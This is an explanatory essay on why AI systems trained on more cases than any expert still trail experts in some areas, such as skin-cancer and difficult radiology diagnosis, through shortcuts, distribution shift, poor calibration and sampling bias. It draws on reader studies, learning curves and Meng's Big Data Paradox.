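# Why AI trained on more cases than any expert can still judge worse than experts

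## What does it mean to say that an AI has seen more cases than any expert?

Most modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples rather than from rules that a programmer writes. To build a system that reads chest X-rays, developers collect many thousands of X-rays, attach a diagnosis to each, and let a program adjust itself until its answers mostly agree with the diagnoses. The collection can contain more X-rays than any doctor reads in a working life. Systems built this way now judge better than human experts in some fields but still judge worse in others, and much of the gap comes from three causes. A system may rely on a cue that goes along with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere (a shortcut). The cases it is used on may differ from the cases it learned from (distribution shift). Or the answers it learned from may have been wrong or misleading (faulty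 labels).

It is natural to think that seeing more cases must lead to better judgment. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for pioneering work on AI, argued for this view in PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023). He asked whether you would rather go to a family doctor who had seen a few thousand patients or one who had seen a few hundred million, "including many with the same rare disease you have". He answered, "You can make much better doctors this way."

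Hinton had reasoned the same way about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, seven years earlier. In 2016, he said that people should stop training new ones because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he based this on the broader experience that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, could draw on.

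The number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system, grew by 55 percent to more than 400, as Lohr reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called the forecast a bad one because cheaper reading leads hospitals to order more scans, and because he had modeled the whole profession on one former student, who interpreted scans and never talked to people.

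Neither reason concerns how well AI reads a scan. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, separates the claim that AI would take over the diagnostic task from the advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on much that lay outside Hinton's expertise. Hospital staffing is therefore a poor test of the first claim, and Hinton still holds it. In the 2026 interview he repeated that the systems will keep improving and the radiologists won't, because the systems "can see a lot more data than the radiologists."

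Carmakers make similar arguments. In *The Future of Transport*, a page advertising its driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla puts its training data at "over 100 years" of real driving scenarios and says its fleet of more than six million cars accumulates a lifetime of driving every ten minutes. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that safe driving without supervision would require roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Carscoops later reported that the fleet had passed 10.03 billion miles and that true autonomy still looked some way off. As Electrek objected, mileage cannot show when a system is ready to take full responsibility for driving.

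Laid out in steps, the reasoning common to these statements goes like this:

1. Experts judge well largely because they have met many cases.
2. An AI system also learns from cases, and the more it learns from, the better it judges.
3. The system has seen far more cases than any expert could in a career.
4. Therefore its judgment deserves more trust than the expert's.

We can call this the argument from volume. It is harder than it looks to decide whether the conclusion follows, and whether experience gives an expert more than a tally of cases. The third premise, at least, seems to be a question of counting.

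### The counts

Radiologists' workloads vary widely. *Workload of radiologists in United States in 2006-2007 and trends since 1991-1992* (2009) reports an American average of 14,900 procedures a year per full-time post. A newer study, covered in Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*, found an average of 49.4 exams a day on 39.1 working days a quarter in early 2024, or about 7,700 a year. It counted per radiologist rather than per full-time post, which may explain some of the difference. At the low end, *The Radiologist Workload Increase; Where Is the Limit?* (2021) followed three newly qualified specialists who averaged only 2,785 procedures in almost nine months. At the two American averages, a radiologist would read roughly 230,000 to 450,000 exams in thirty years.

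A 2005 survey reported by Dermatology Times found that dermatologists saw an average of 6,717 patients a year, which would be about 200,000 over thirty years. The best-known AI counterpart is Stanford's 2017 skin-cancer network, whose developers used nearly 130,000 images from the internet, according to PBS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Diagnose Melanoma*. Assuming a driver covers about 12,000 miles a year, fifty years of driving comes to 600,000 miles.

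| Expert | Cases in a career | AI counterpart | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | About 230,000 exams (30 years at the 2024 rate in Radiology Business) | Scan-reading tools, as of 2025 | No single total, since most tools detect one finding in one type of image (Gans) |
| Dermatologist | About 200,000 patients (30 years at the 2005 rate in Dermatology Times) | Stanford skin-cancer network, 2017 | Nearly 130,000 images (PBS) |
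| Driver | About 600,000 miles (assumed) | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised), 2026 | Over 100 years of driving scenarios (Tesla); 10.03 billion fleet miles (Carscoops) |

The premise seems to hold for driving, since 10 billion miles is nearly 17,000 driving lifetimes, but it doesn't hold for dermatology. A dermatologist working at the 2005 rate will have seen more than 130,000 patients by the end of their twentieth year of practice, so a mid-career specialist has seen more patients than the Stanford network had training images. Many of those patients have acne or a rash, and the network may be well ahead on skin cancer alone. But its images covered some two thousand diseases, an average of about 65 images for each. Even when the total is large, there may be few examples of the disease a particular patient has, and Hinton's question depended on there being many.

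### How a model learns from a case

The word "see" also covers very different things. A neural network, the kind of model behind most of these systems, is a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The formula takes an X-ray as a grid of brightness values and, by multiplying and adding, produces a number between 0 and 1, which the developers read as the probability of, say, pneumonia. The weights start out random, so the output is worthless at first.

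Training improves it one correction at a time. Each training example pairs an X-ray with a label, the answer attached to it. Suppose the label is "pneumonia" and the output is 0.2. A scoring rule turns the mismatch into a single number, the loss. The usual rule takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeled answer, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

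new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

When the model processes the same X-ray again, its output might be 0.25 and the loss about 1.4. After many thousands of these corrections across the whole collection, the outputs mostly match the labels.

Under this procedure, the model can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, whether or not it relates to lungs or infection. The procedure also treats each label as correct, even if the patient had something else.

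### Why the counts are not like for like

The table's units make its comparison even less reliable, because an image is not the same as a case. Applied Radiology's *The radiologist's gerbil wheel* reports that the average CT exam at the Mayo Clinic, a scan that produces a stack of cross-sections through the body, grew from 82 images in 1999 to 679 in 2010. At 679 images each, about 190 CT exams contain as many images as the Stanford network learned from, and a radiologist reading 49 exams a day would finish them within a week. But counting images would overstate the radiologist's experience just as badly, because neighboring slices of one chest are nearly identical and teach far less than the same number of patients would.

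Developers also collect much more data than they train on. According to a Tesla account reported by Teslarati, the fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and software picks out the most valuable samples. At that rate, the fleet produces the "over 100 years" in Tesla's advertisement in about five hours. If the company means a hundred years of unbroken driving, that is 876,000 hours, or 48 lifetimes of driving an hour a day for fifty years. That is far fewer than 17,000 lifetimes, though it is still a lot of driving, and a well-chosen sample may be worth more than raw mileage.

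Repetition also inflates the numbers. Training usually goes through the same images many times, often with slight rotation or cropping. Thirty passes over 130,000 images make 3.9 million viewings without adding any patients.

Developers of foundation models (large models that learn from broad data before being applied to particular tasks) often start with huge collections of images that have no diagnoses attached. They hide part of each image and train the model to fill in the missing part. The model can learn a great deal about what scans look like this way, but to learn which scans showed cancer, it needs a labeled set, which is usually far smaller.

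The last difference matters most for chatbots, because the language models underneath them learn mainly from text. In the PBS interview, Hinton spoke of AI that has read every novel ever written. Reading a million case reports can be very valuable, but it differs from seeing a million patients because someone has already decided which details to include in each report, and journals prefer unusual cases to ordinary ones.

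### What a test score measures

The number of cases a system has seen reveals little about how well it judges, so the obvious alternative is to test it. Good results on the training examples are almost no evidence of how it will do on new cases, because a model with millions of weights can fit those examples one by one, much as a student can memorize the answers to old exams. Developers therefore keep some labeled cases out of training, called the test set, and score the model on its answers to them.

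How much a model's test score tells us depends heavily on where the test set came from. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 X-rays and the developers set aside 10,000 at random for testing. The test X-rays came from the same machines as the training ones, the same staff positioned the patients, and the same radiologists labeled the images. Unless the developers split the collection by patient, some patients appear in both sets. Any local peculiarity that helped the model in training will help it again in the test. The score is then a fair estimate of how the model would do on more X-rays from that hospital in those years, but it may be far too high for a hospital across town. The standard remedy is external validation, which tests the model on cases from a place or period that supplied none of the training data.

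The scores need careful reading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model flags 40 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 healthy patients.

- Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the model catches: 40 out of 50, or 80 percent.
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it correctly clears: 855 out of 950, or 90 percent.
- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5 percent.

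Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and the easiest to be misled by. A program that called everyone healthy would score 95 percent on the same patients without finding a single case. Sensitivity and specificity reveal this failure, but they depend on a threshold. The model outputs a probability, so somebody has to decide how high it must be before a patient is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also raises more false alarms.

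Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the example there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.92 would mean that the model ranks 43,700 of them correctly. A high AUC shows that a model ranks patients well, but not that anyone has set a sensible threshold. It is also hard to compare with a doctor's performance, because a doctor usually answers yes or no, which gives one sensitivity and one specificity rather than a ranking.

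The simplest standard for judging better than an expert is giving more correct answers on the cases where the system will be used. Results on a public test set meet that standard only if the test resembles the intended use, and speed and price don't count. Where a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm, the two kinds of error need to be counted separately, because a system can make fewer errors of one kind than an expert but more of the other. The most direct evidence comes from a reader study, in which experts and models judge the same cases and their answers are ideally checked against a result independent of both, such as a biopsy.

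Experts also make mistakes. Knowable Magazine puts the average human error rate for diagnostic images at 3 to 5 percent, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. It also cautions that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that a radiologist would not.

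## Where do current models still trail experts?

In dermatology, the largest recent reader study put experienced doctors narrowly ahead of the best AI system they faced. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 652 physicians with three AI systems. Its senior author, the French dermatologist Luc Thomas, said in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that his students had prompted the study by repeatedly asking why they should learn the complicated signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if AI could already recognize them. He also thought most earlier comparisons had been unfair to doctors because they were so unlike real consultations.

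His group therefore used a test it had long given to students. Its 1,117 cases include melanomas and moles, but also other skin cancers, harmless lookalikes and some very rare tumors. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, each case came with the patient's details, the lesion's history, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image (a close-up through a special magnifier). Image quality was as uneven as in daily practice. Each reader got 100 randomly chosen cases and had to assign every lesion to one of nine diagnostic categories.

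The oldest of the three AI systems was a convolutional neural network, the type of image model behind Stanford's 2017 skin-cancer network. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a foundation model for dermatology. Yan, Yu and colleagues pretrained it on more than 2 million skin images from 11 institutions, without using diagnoses at that stage (*A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology*, 2024). One version judged the dermoscopic image alone, while the "multimodal" version also used the ordinary photographs and the patient's details.

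| Reader | Average accuracy over nine categories |
|---|---|
| Physicians with over 10 years' experience of dermoscopy | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, image-only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, multimodal | 66.3% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| Older network | 56.7% |

The most experienced physicians outscored image-only PanDerm by two cases in a hundred. That gap is small compared with the spread of scores, which had a standard deviation of 5.7 points for those physicians and 3.5 for PanDerm. If both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen expert's result would beat a randomly chosen PanDerm result only about 62 percent of the time. With this much overlap, Thomas's statement that all the experts in the database did better than the most advanced system is probably true only of their average. PanDerm clearly beat physicians with less than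 three years' experience and matched those with three to ten.

At the 2005 survey's rate, a dermatologist sees about 67,000 patients in ten years. PanDerm was pretrained on about thirty times that many images, but this didn't make it more accurate than experts. The extra images probably did help, since Yan and colleagues found that PanDerm's scores rose as they increased its pretraining set from 0.8 to 1.8 million images.

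PanDerm did best on a simpler question, whether a lesion was benign or malignant. The image-only version had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the physicians as a group. Its specificity was 94 percent, compared with 65 percent for the physicians. These figures imply sensitivities of about 70 and 65 percent, respectively. At those rates, among 1,000 lesions, 50 of them malignant, PanDerm would miss about 15 cancers and raise 57 false alarms, while the physicians would miss 17 or 18 cancers and raise more than 330 false alarms.

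That is a large advantage for the AI, but the most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity, meaning they missed the fewest cancers. They were also better at naming the disease, which matters because a melanoma and a slow-growing skin cancer need different treatment.

Oddly, PanDerm did worse when it had more information about the patient. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) suggests that distribution shift is the likely reason, because the ordinary photographs in the training data were close-ups and those in the test were taken from farther away. It also reports that many of the cancers both versions missed were on the hands and feet, which may be rare in public training sets. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

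The participants were mostly French, and most patients were of European origin; few had darker skin. The researchers probably did not want PanDerm to fail, since the author list in Dermatology Times includes several of its developers.

Thomas called the idea that more images would close the gap "just a hypothesis", because the images would need known diagnoses and would be very expensive to gather. But that expense doesn't show that more images would fail to help. He also said that the classification of diseases keeps changing, so the expert performance that models have to match changes too.

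### Difficult scans

The gap was much wider on *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a test from Ashoka University in India that uses difficult scans (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose AI models took the test, which had 50 cases. Each case was an X-ray, CT or MRI image with no patient history, and the reader had to name the single most specific diagnosis. An exact answer earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

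The radiologists scored 83 percent and the trainees 45 percent. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30 percent, just ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 29 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 came last with 1 percent. In a separate run through GPT-5's developer interface, giving the model more time to reason raised its score only from 25 to 26 percent, while its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

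The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. In one case, GPT-5 missed a ureterocele, a ballooning of the lower end of the tube from the kidney to the bladder. It described cysts in normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another case, it listed several signs of over-inflated lungs and then concluded that the X-ray was normal.

It also tended to diagnose pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung when the patient had a rarer chest condition. Datta and colleagues think this is probably because public datasets contain so many common cases, though they present this as a tendency rather than an established mechanism. If they are right, training on more scans in the same proportions might do little for patients with rare diseases.

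These scores went out of date within months. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, November 2025) reported that Google's new model scored 51 percent on the same 50 cases with the same prompt. It averaged 57 percent over three further runs through the developer interface. It also recognized an acute appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a bowel obstruction.

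Gemini 3.0 Pro may not have surpassed the trainees, despite the paper's title. The original paper gives the trainees 45 percent overall, but 57 percent on CT, 58 on MRI and 53 on X-rays. The overall score can't be an average of these three, because it is lower than all of them. Weighting the three scores by the number of cases gives 56 percent, which would put the trainees about level with Gemini 3.0 Pro. The same calculation gives the radiologists 87 percent instead of 83, so they were well ahead either way.

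General-purpose models also did badly in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, which the developers of a specialized radiology model released in July 2026. They tested models on 70 exam sheets in the style of the British qualifying exam for radiologists, and no general-purpose model passed any of them. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, didn't pass any either, so medical training was not enough by itself. The developers had an obvious interest in this result, and on part of the exam they set a pass mark well above the 50 percent or so that their own radiologists thought right.

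In summer 2026 the Ashoka group followed up with RadLE 2.0, which compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But every model trailed them on the main score, which also takes confidence into account.

### Confidence and declining to answer

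A radiologist who is unsure about a scan can say so, and someone else can take a second look. For an AI system to be useful in the same way, its stated confidence has to match how often it is right. Researchers call this calibration. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 90 percent confidence, about nine in ten of them are right.

In RadLE 2.0, each answer is either a diagnosis with a confidence rating from 0 to 4 or "I don't know". A high-confidence diagnosis earns 10 points if it is correct and loses 10 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum over 200 cases is 2,000 points.

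Suppose three readers look at the ureterocele that GPT-5 missed:

- The first names it correctly with full confidence and gains 10 points.
- The second diagnoses polycystic kidney disease with full confidence and loses 10.
- The third answers "I don't know" and scores 0.

The second and third readers score 10 points apart under this rule, but they would have the same ordinary accuracy score because neither got the diagnosis right.

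The rule also determines when it is worth answering. If a reader has a probability *p* of being right, a fully confident answer earns on average:

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

This is positive only if *p* is above one half. A reader with a 30 percent chance of being right loses 4 points on average by answering with full confidence, and would do better to decline. A reader who gets 100 cases right and 100 wrong, always with full confidence, scores 0. If they had declined 60 of the cases they got wrong, they would have scored 600.

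The radiologists scored 988.7 points, or about 4.9 a case, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, or about 3.8 a case. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model but scored lower than Claude Fable 5, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at declining cases it was likely to get wrong. The Decoder reports that the open-weight models (which anyone can download) and the specialized medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The researchers say that several models would have scored much better by declining more often.

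Still, the score doesn't measure calibration alone. Two readers who practice medicine very differently could both reach the radiologists' total, one by getting about 149 cases right and 51 wrong with full confidence, the other by getting 99 right and declining the remaining 101. The stronger evidence of a calibration problem is that a model can nearly match the radiologists on accuracy but fall behind them when confidence is scored too.

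A model should sometimes answer even when it is unsure. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four open models on eight sittings of the Spanish exam for specialist medical training, which penalizes wrong answers. On that exam, giving an answer raises the expected score if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being right. Even the least confident tenth of each model's answers were right 29 to 47 percent of the time, so none of the models gained by leaving questions blank.

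The models' confidence was also informative. For the three larger models, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.80. With a threshold of 50 percent, as for fully confident answers in RadLE 2.0, withholding those least confident answers would have been better. So even when a model's confidence is a useful guide to its reliability, the decision to answer also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

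Confident mistakes are most dangerous for people who can't recognize them. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study published in August 2026 in which good explanations from a language model led readers to accept correct advice but could also make them rely on wrong advice. The researchers suggested that expertise may protect against this. Patients who upload scans to a chatbot usually lack that expertise.

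The Ashoka group plans to keep adding models to RadLE 2.0, but scores for models newer than its summer 2026 lineup are hard to find.

### Cases that every system failed

A smaller test from October 2026 produced even lower scores. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) gave 32 real patient cases, mostly from orthopedics, to seven AI systems, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. They used the public apps that patients use, at the highest reasoning settings. An orthopedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed the grades.

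Only 47 of the 224 answers (21 percent) passed. The best systems passed 8 cases and the worst passed 5, a difference too small to rank them. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases. In one, a 73-year-old woman fell three years after a knee replacement, and her knee became painful and swollen. Most systems diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but from the same X-ray, some placed it in the thighbone and others in the shinbone. Two recommended another knee replacement, which the graders considered completely unnecessary.

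No system expressed doubt, asked for better images or declined to answer in any of the cases it failed. This fits the finding from RadLE 2.0, although ClinEdge didn't ask for confidence ratings or explicitly invite the systems to decline.

On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second company's AI is not really a second opinion, and they suspect that similar training data is the cause. They may be right, but some agreement is unsurprising because several of the wrong options matched answers the systems had given when they had no options to choose from. Across all the cases, pairs of systems got the same verdict 74 percent of the time, compared with the 67 percent expected if their failures were independent, which suggests some shared weakness, but not a very strong one.

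A small change in question format also often changed whether a system passed. Six of the patients' cases appeared twice, once with multiple-choice options and once without. In 16 of 42 comparisons, the same system passed one version and failed the other. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each system answered each version only once.

ClinEdge can't show that the systems trail experts, because no doctors took the test. The researchers say a surgical trainee should be able to handle the material, but they haven't tested this yet. They plan to add a group of physicians. They also included a case only if it had a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching, such as an easily overlooked second fracture, and they caution against reading the results as everyday error rates. They may sell evaluations on the 28 cases they have kept private, which gives them a commercial interest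 in the test.

### How much the gaps reveal

The choice of cases affects all of these comparisons. *Benchmarking AI in Radiology* (2026), a webinar from the Radiological Society of North America, distinguishes tests of rare or difficult cases, which may reveal how a system fails, from large tests of routine cases, which may better estimate how it performs in a clinic.

A model can trail experts badly on hard scans but only slightly overall. Suppose that 5 percent of a hospital's scans are as hard as those in the first version of RadLE, and that a model scores 30 percent on them while radiologists score 83. If the two do equally well on all the other scans, the radiologists' overall lead is 0.05 × 53, or 2.65 percentage points. If the model were instead 3 points better on the other scans, it would be slightly ahead overall. It would still be a bad choice for patients with difficult scans,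 who may need an expert most.

The selection can also favor the humans. Two radiologists picked the RadLE cases, and they kept a case only if both had seen its type in the previous five years and the image showed one clear diagnosis. This probably removed many cases that would have stumped the radiologists taking the test, but nobody screened out the cases that would stump a model. The 83 percent also comes from only four radiologists, who may not be typical.

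Radiologists normally know why a patient came in, can often look at earlier scans, and scroll through all the images of a CT exam rather than judging one picture. RadLE withheld this information from both the radiologists and the models, and it is hard to say which group was hurt more. In the skin study, the physicians had the patient's details and ordinary photographs, while the best version of PanDerm had only the dermoscopic image. Some of the experts' two-point lead may therefore come from the extra information rather than from greater skill at reading images.

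Publication also lags behind AI development. The skin study appeared in June 2026 but tested a model that its developers had described in 2024. On RadLE, the best AI score rose from 30 to 51 percent between September and November 2025. Neither gap is necessarily permanent, but recent models still have trouble with images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers that 18 models gave on simple tasks.

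Even where the gap is real, these studies don't identify its cause. The models may have had too few examples of a disease, learned from images unlike those in the test, or lacked information that the doctors had. It's also unclear whether the general-purpose chatbots were trained on more scans than a radiologist has seen, because their developers don't publish the number. Researchers could test one possible cause directly by adding images of melanomas of the hands and feet to PanDerm's training data, changing nothing else, and checking whether it still missed these melanomas.

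## Why does more data not always reduce error?

Adding melanomas of the hands and feet to PanDerm's training data would be a different remedy from adding another million of the usual skin images. Whether more of the usual images would help depends on how much of the model's error comes from having too few examples.

### The part that shrinks and the part that doesn't

Researchers study this with learning curves, which plot a model's error against its number of training examples. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) divides a typical curve into three regions. With very few examples, the model struggles to learn anything. Error then falls steadily over a long stretch, and finally the curve levels off. A simple formula for the last two regions is:

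error = *c* + *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed for a given model and task. The first term, *c*, is the irreducible error, which remains however large *n* becomes. The second term is the reducible error, which shrinks toward zero as *n* grows.

"Irreducible" error only means error that more examples of the same kind won't reduce. The X-ray may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, which also limits an expert who sees nothing else. Systematic label errors can also raise the error floor (random ones partly cancel out over many examples), as can distribution shift, but neither necessarily affects the expert.

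Suppose that for some task, error = 0.08 + 0.5 × *n*^(−0.3), and that an expert is wrong 6 percent of the time.

| Training examples | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 11.2% |
| 1 million | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 million | 0.2% | 8.2% |

Every tenfold increase in data halves the reducible part of the error, but the model never matches the expert's accuracy, because even infinite data would leave its error rate at 8 percent. If the developers lowered this floor to 4 percent by correcting some labels and collecting more suitable cases, the model would match the expert with about 46,000 examples.

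Where a curve will level off is hard to predict. In this example, error falls from 14.3 to 11.2 percent between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, but a floor of 8 percent can't be inferred from those two figures alone. Reaching a floor may also take so much data that it doesn't matter in practice. The 2017 paper found a floor in toy problems but had not yet reached one in any real application. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) derives a floor mathematically for a simplified task, removing noise from signals, and shows that it depends on the amount of noise.

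Real learning curves also don't always follow the formula. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured curves for 28 learning methods, mostly older ones applied to tables of data, and found that about 14 percent of the curves were significantly irregular. In some of these, error fell unevenly. In others, it rose as data was added, and in a few of those it never came back down. The share of irregular curves was 1.5 percent for decision trees and 28 percent for a simple type of neural network.

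### How a tiny bias can cancel out a huge sample

Opinion polls provide a clear mathematical example of error that doesn't always shrink as the sample grows. A poll uses the average answer in a sample to estimate the average in a population. Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) derives an exact formula for the difference between the two averages.

Suppose that *n* people out of a population of *N* respond. Give everyone in the population two numbers: *G* is their answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and *R* is 1 if they responded and 0 if they didn't. The derivation then takes four steps:

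1. The sample average is the total of *R* × *G* over the whole population, divided by the total of *R*. Dividing both totals by *N* gives mean(*RG*) / mean(*R*), and mean(*R*) is just *f* = *n*/*N*, the fraction of people who responded.
2. Subtracting the true average, mean(*G*), gives an error of [mean(*RG*) − mean(*R*) × mean(*G*)] / *f*. The part in brackets is the covariance of *R* and *G*, which is positive if people who would say yes are more likely to respond.
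3. A covariance equals the correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), because *R* is always 0 or 1. Call the standard deviation of the answers σ.
4. The error is therefore ρ × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × σ / *f*, which simplifies to:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

The three factors measure how biased the sample is, how much of the population is missing from it, and how much the answers vary. The formula holds however people came to respond, as long as they answer truthfully.

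We can check the formula on a group of ten people, five of whom would say yes. Only four respond, and three of those say yes, so the poll gives 75 percent when the truth is 50. Here ρ, the correlation between responding and saying yes, is about 0.41, √(6/4) is about 1.22, and σ, the standard deviation of the ten answers, is 0.5. Their product is 0.25, which is the poll's error of 25 percentage points.

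When pollsters choose people at random, ρ is typically around 1/√*N*. For the 231.6 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016, that is less than 0.0001. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, ρ can be much larger. Meng compared a large 2016 election survey with the results in each state and found that ρ was typically about −0.005 for Trump voters, meaning they were slightly less likely to respond.

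Even a correlation of −0.005 between supporting Trump and responding to a poll can noticeably bias the result. Suppose the country is evenly split and 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, respond. The correlation would be −0.005 if 0.95 percent of Trump supporters responded, compared with 1.05 percent of everyone else. Trump would then get 47.5 percent in the poll, 2.5 points too low.

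The effective sample size is the size of a truly random sample that would typically be this far off. The squared error of a small random sample of size *m* averages σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's formula gives:

*m* = *n* / ((*N* − *n*) × ρ²)

With 1 percent of the population responding, (*N* − *n*)/*n* is 99, so *m* = 1/(99 × 0.005²), or about 404. The 2.3 million responses therefore give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would. The 2.3 million figure is Meng's rough guess at the combined total for all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign.

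The usual margin of error leaves out ρ. For 2.3 million responses, it would be less than 0.07 points, but the actual error is 2.5 points. More responses would narrow the margin further around a wrong answer, making us more confident in it. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

A larger dataset can still be more accurate if it covers most of the population. Meng compares administrative records covering 80 percent of a population with a survey of 1 percent, answered by 60 percent of those sampled. The records would be more accurate unless the correlation between whether a person is included and the value being measured was more than about 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. But a medical dataset rarely covers close to 80 percent of the patients a system will be used on, partly because many of them haven't fallen ill yet.

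### A survey of 250,000 people that lost to one of 1,000

During the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published how many adults had received a first dose. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues checked three online surveys against these figures in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Nature, 2021).

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
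|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10. The Axios–Ipsos survey's stated range of uncertainty included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

Ipsos recruited people by mail from a list of home addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none, while the Facebook survey invited active Facebook users. The Facebook survey's organizers gave more weight to groups that responded less, but they didn't weight by education, and adults without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Weighting alone wouldn't have solved the problem, since the Census survey weighted by education and race and was still off by more than ten points. When Bradley and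 colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos survey by age and gender alone, to roughly match Facebook's weighting, its estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's estimate at that time was 11 points too high.

Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports that in India the Facebook survey was off by 37 points on average, while a telephone survey a tenth of its size was off by 14. The telephone survey's 2,700 weekly responses were still only about as accurate as a random sample of 9.

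Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the American Facebook survey, thought this was the wrong test. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to an early version of the Nature paper, they agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination but said they had designed it to detect trends and compare places. They found that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer, to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did. Those sample sizes are far larger than 10 but far smaller than 250,000.

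This objection seems partly right. If a survey is 10 points too high in two successive weeks, the bias disappears when you subtract one result from the other. In a 2023 preprint of their study, Yang and colleagues estimated the American survey's effective sample size at about 10,000 for weekly changes in vaccination and 15 for the overall rate. But the bias grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how quickly vaccination was rising.

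An AI model that overestimates every patient's risk by the same amount can still rank the patients perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. Its bias matters only if doctors use the risk estimates themselves, rather than just the ranking.

### When a skewed sample still teaches the right rule

Meng's formula is about averages, and he left predictions about individuals for a later paper. But most AI systems are trained to predict an answer from the details of a case, and a skewed sample can work well for that.

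Suppose a taxi company charges $3 plus $2 a mile, and you have receipts only for short trips. The average fare on your receipts will be much lower than the average for all the company's trips. But if you fit a straight line to the receipts, you can recover the price rule and predict the fare for a 40-mile trip. Your sample is badly skewed, but the prediction is still right because long trips follow the same rule and a straight line can express it.

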